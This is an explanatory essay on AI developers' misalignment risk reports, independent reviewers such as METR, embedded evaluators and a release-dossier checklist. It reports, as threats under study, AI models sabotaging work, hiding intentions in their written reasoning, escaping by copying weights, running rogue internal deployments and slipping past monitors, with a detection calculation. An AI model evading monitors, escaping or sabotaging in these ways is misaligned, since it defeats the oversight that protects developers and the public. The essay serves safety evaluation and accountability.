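An exercise inside Anthropic gives some independent support. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks there playing a misaligned model and disabled or fooled the monitoring with modest effort. But monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models. That conclusion depends on models having to plan where monitors can see, so it is another version of the claim about covert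 capabilities, not an additional layer of protection.

Several facts weaken the claim. According to Mowshowitz's account, the August report disclosed that training had put considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to write what the grader rewards. The report also disclosed that unrestricted agents had in one instance worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Mythos 5.1 is also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning, so the claim needs fresh evidence for each new model.

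### One attempt or fifty

Anthropic separately argues that it would usually prevent the harm, because a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to do serious damage. Many of those attempts would be monitored, the monitors would notice at least one, and staff would then act.

Suppose that 80% of sabotage attempts happen in monitored places and the monitors catch one in ten of those. Each attempt then has an 8% chance of exposing the model. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that the monitors catch at least one is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or about 98%. So even fairly weak monitoring can be effective against slow, repeated sabotage, although it would catch a single attempt only 8% of the time.

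Anthropic therefore separately considers irreversible threats, such as a model copying its weights to computers outside the company, and argues that it would probably prevent harm from these too. Mowshowitz was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping, and rejected its reasons for expecting little harm if one did.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also optimistic. A monitor that misreads a situation once will tend to keep misreading it, as one of Anthropic's did with Mythos 5. Anthropic could test this part of the argument more directly than most other parts by measuring how often monitors catch a whole series of related actions and how much of its internal use the monitors cover.

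### From "very low" to "low"

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's individual claims would have supported a rating of very low for the pathways it covered. It chose low because it had become less certain, and also because of the cyber-test incidents. Choosing a higher rating because of uncertainty makes sense if much of the risk comes from the chance that a central claim is wrong, as in the invented example. The company also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, so it could hardly have rated the total risk very low.

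Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth break-in while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its original search had missed the break-in because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. By 9 September it had not yet assessed the incident at AISI.

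### What connects a risk report to a release

None of these reports authorized a release. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months when Anthropic published the pilot, and Mythos 5 had been out for two months when the August report appeared. As Constantin notes, the August report covers only the period up to 15 July. Covering a fixed period lets Anthropic include Model 2, which had no launch to prompt an assessment, but it also means that new models usually come out between reports.

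The company fills the gap with updates. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the argument consisted of the February report, an April update for Mythos Preview and the new system card. In the card, Anthropic had to explain what was different about a model more capable than any before it, and it noted that releasing Fable 5 to the public created new routes to harm.

This arrangement is efficient when models change slowly, and the Opus 4.6 report used it carefully, listing the claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to cover a later model. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's. METR also thought that training had changed enough between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. If METR was right, an argument carried forward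 from February to June was even weaker, because it spanned the large change to Mythos Preview.

The ratings are also hard to follow across updates. In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The June card calls the risk low and says this assessment "remains" in place. In August, Anthropic first presented low as a step up from February. Someone who read only the cards could easily have missed the change.

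In each system card, a developer could list every claim in the latest risk report that the new model might make false, with the evidence that the claim still holds. This would make the report's connection to the release much clearer. For Mythos 5, the claim about hiding would have been near the top of the list.

### Inside four companies

In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, focusing on the agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI.

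METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs by itself without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things agents can do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards).

METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

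METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's very low risk rating for the same period, though it sounds more alarming. METR was judging whether a rogue deployment could start, whereas Anthropic was judging whether misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe. A small group of rogue agents that the company soon shuts down might do little damage, but the finding is still a reason to worry about how long that will remain true.

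The advantage of METR's method over a report written by the developer is that METR periodically assesses the company, so the company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house. The method's main weakness is that every participant volunteered, on terms that METR described unusually frankly.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing it. METR names four participants, but readers can't tell whether another company withdrew. METR also wrote that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It needs good relationships with them to do this work. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is a reason to believe it. Still, if the report mentions no problem at a particular company,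 that is only weak evidence that METR found none.

### What outside reviewers need

Access to a model is different from access to information about it. Anyone can download many of DeepSeek's models and examine their weights, and METR evaluated several of them in 2025 without the company's involvement. METR could measure what those models did, but had no inside information about how DeepSeek trained them or used them internally. A tester with an ordinary account has the least access and sees only the model's answers. A tester with more access might also get a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, permission to fine-tune it, details of its training, and conversations with staff.

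How much access and information a reviewer needs depends on the question. An ordinary account may be enough to find out whether the public can get around a filter. To judge whether a model could hide its intentions, a reviewer needs to see its reasoning and know whether training rewarded the model for making that reasoning look good.

For the pilot, METR received the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from the alignment tests, and answers from staff. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which the conclusion depended, and to say whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

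Private conversations with a developer can both reassure and worry an outside reviewer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR that one experiment on completing suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. The public report included neither fact. Learning them made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes nobody had found.

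#### Time

Anthropic finished its main draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October, which left about ten weeks for review. Testers who work on a model before launch often get only a few days or two weeks. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic improved the report.

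Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. If a ten-week review had begun when each model was ready, it would have ended around the time of the next release. Reviewers can avoid this by starting during training, or by studying the company continuously and checking only what has changed. Either way, they need access to the company before it chooses a release date.

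#### The right to publish

The terms have varied a great deal, even for the same reviewer and mostly the same company.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Redact its own non-public information or leave silently, but not veto the public report |
| Review of the August misalignment argument, October 2026 | The internal version of the risk report | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
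| Study of AI-accelerated research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions when the company reviewed their work. They call their own review relatively lightweight because they based it solely on the company's report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review but had not done so when the report came out.

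A company's power to block publication matters even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften criticism in advance or the public may hear only about the reviews that went well. When a reviewer has the right to disclose redactions, readers at least know where to be careful. In the study of AI-accelerated research, METR used this right to report that most of its best evidence was missing from the public version.

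Some redactions are legitimate. METR judged the redactions in the first two Anthropic reports by how extensive they were, whether the stated reasons were convincing, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected its conclusions. It found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, mostly to protect intellectual property, and thought them largely justified. An assurance that the hidden text changes little is much more useful from an outsider who has read it than from the company.

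### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and could publish its conclusions without a company veto.

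Evaluators inside a company can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and speak to the people who make them. They can also notice gaps the company would not have thought to report. The fourth break-in was discovered when Anthropic was only preparing transcripts for METR, which suggests that a more thorough outside search might find much more.

The writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the arrangement is close to worthless as a check because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and close ties to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

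Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a release and that it has a contract rather than a bank supervisor's legal authority. But a reviewer without legal power can still make a weak argument harder to defend. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its evidence several times, including over whether it was plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold for automated research. A reviewer that merely approved what it was shown would probably not have done this. These disagreements don't show what METR would do if a finding threatened its access.

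Payment raises a similar problem. METR accepts no money for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code.

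By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic for its survival, but a firm that sells services to a developer and relies on the developer's product has reasons to keep the relationship friendly. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

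Until such standards exist, the most practical protection is probably to have several evaluators with different funders, and to publish their terms. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models, and the company was in early talks with Hugging Face. If one evaluator lost its access, the others could say so, provided their contracts allowed it.

### A checklist for a release dossier

A release dossier is all the material behind a decision to deploy a model, including its system card, any risk report it relies on and the outside reviews. From it, the reader should be able to name a person or organisation in the last column of every row below. If the only name is the developer's, the evidence may still be good, but nobody else has tested whether the developer interpreted it fairly.

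| Question | Evidence to look for | Likely gap | Who should have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the developer deploying? | The model version, its tools, its users and the date when the argument expires | The tests used an earlier version, or the dossier leaves out staff and contractors | Someone with a list of every route to the model |
| Could it cause severe harm? | Capability results with strong elicitation, human comparisons and thresholds set in advance | The model failed only because testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts | Outside testers with a version that has no safeguards |
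| Do the safeguards hold? | Attacks on the complete system, with the time and money they took | A safeguard that works in tests is switched off somewhere in use | Attackers who choose their own methods |
| What does the model tend to do? | Varied propensity tests, and monitoring of real work | The model recognised the tests, or nobody tested the situation that matters | Outside testers with private scenarios |
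| Could it hide bad behaviour? | Tests of hiding after fine-tuning, and an account of how training graded its reasoning | The developer treats a clean record as proof that there is nothing to find | Reviewers who can see raw reasoning and training details |
| Would anyone stop it in time? | Detection rates, and the share of the model's work that monitors cover | Monitoring works only against repeated attempts | A team that tests the monitoring from inside the company |
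| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | A written argument about this model, with the remaining risk stated | The argument concerns an older model | A reviewer who gives a verdict on each claim |
| What result would have stopped the release? | A limit and a consequence, both set before testing | Every possible result leads to release | A board or other body that does not run the launch |
| How free were the reviewers? | Their access, time, funding and right to publish | Silent withdrawal, undisclosed redactions or an unused veto | The reviewers, in a statement of their own |
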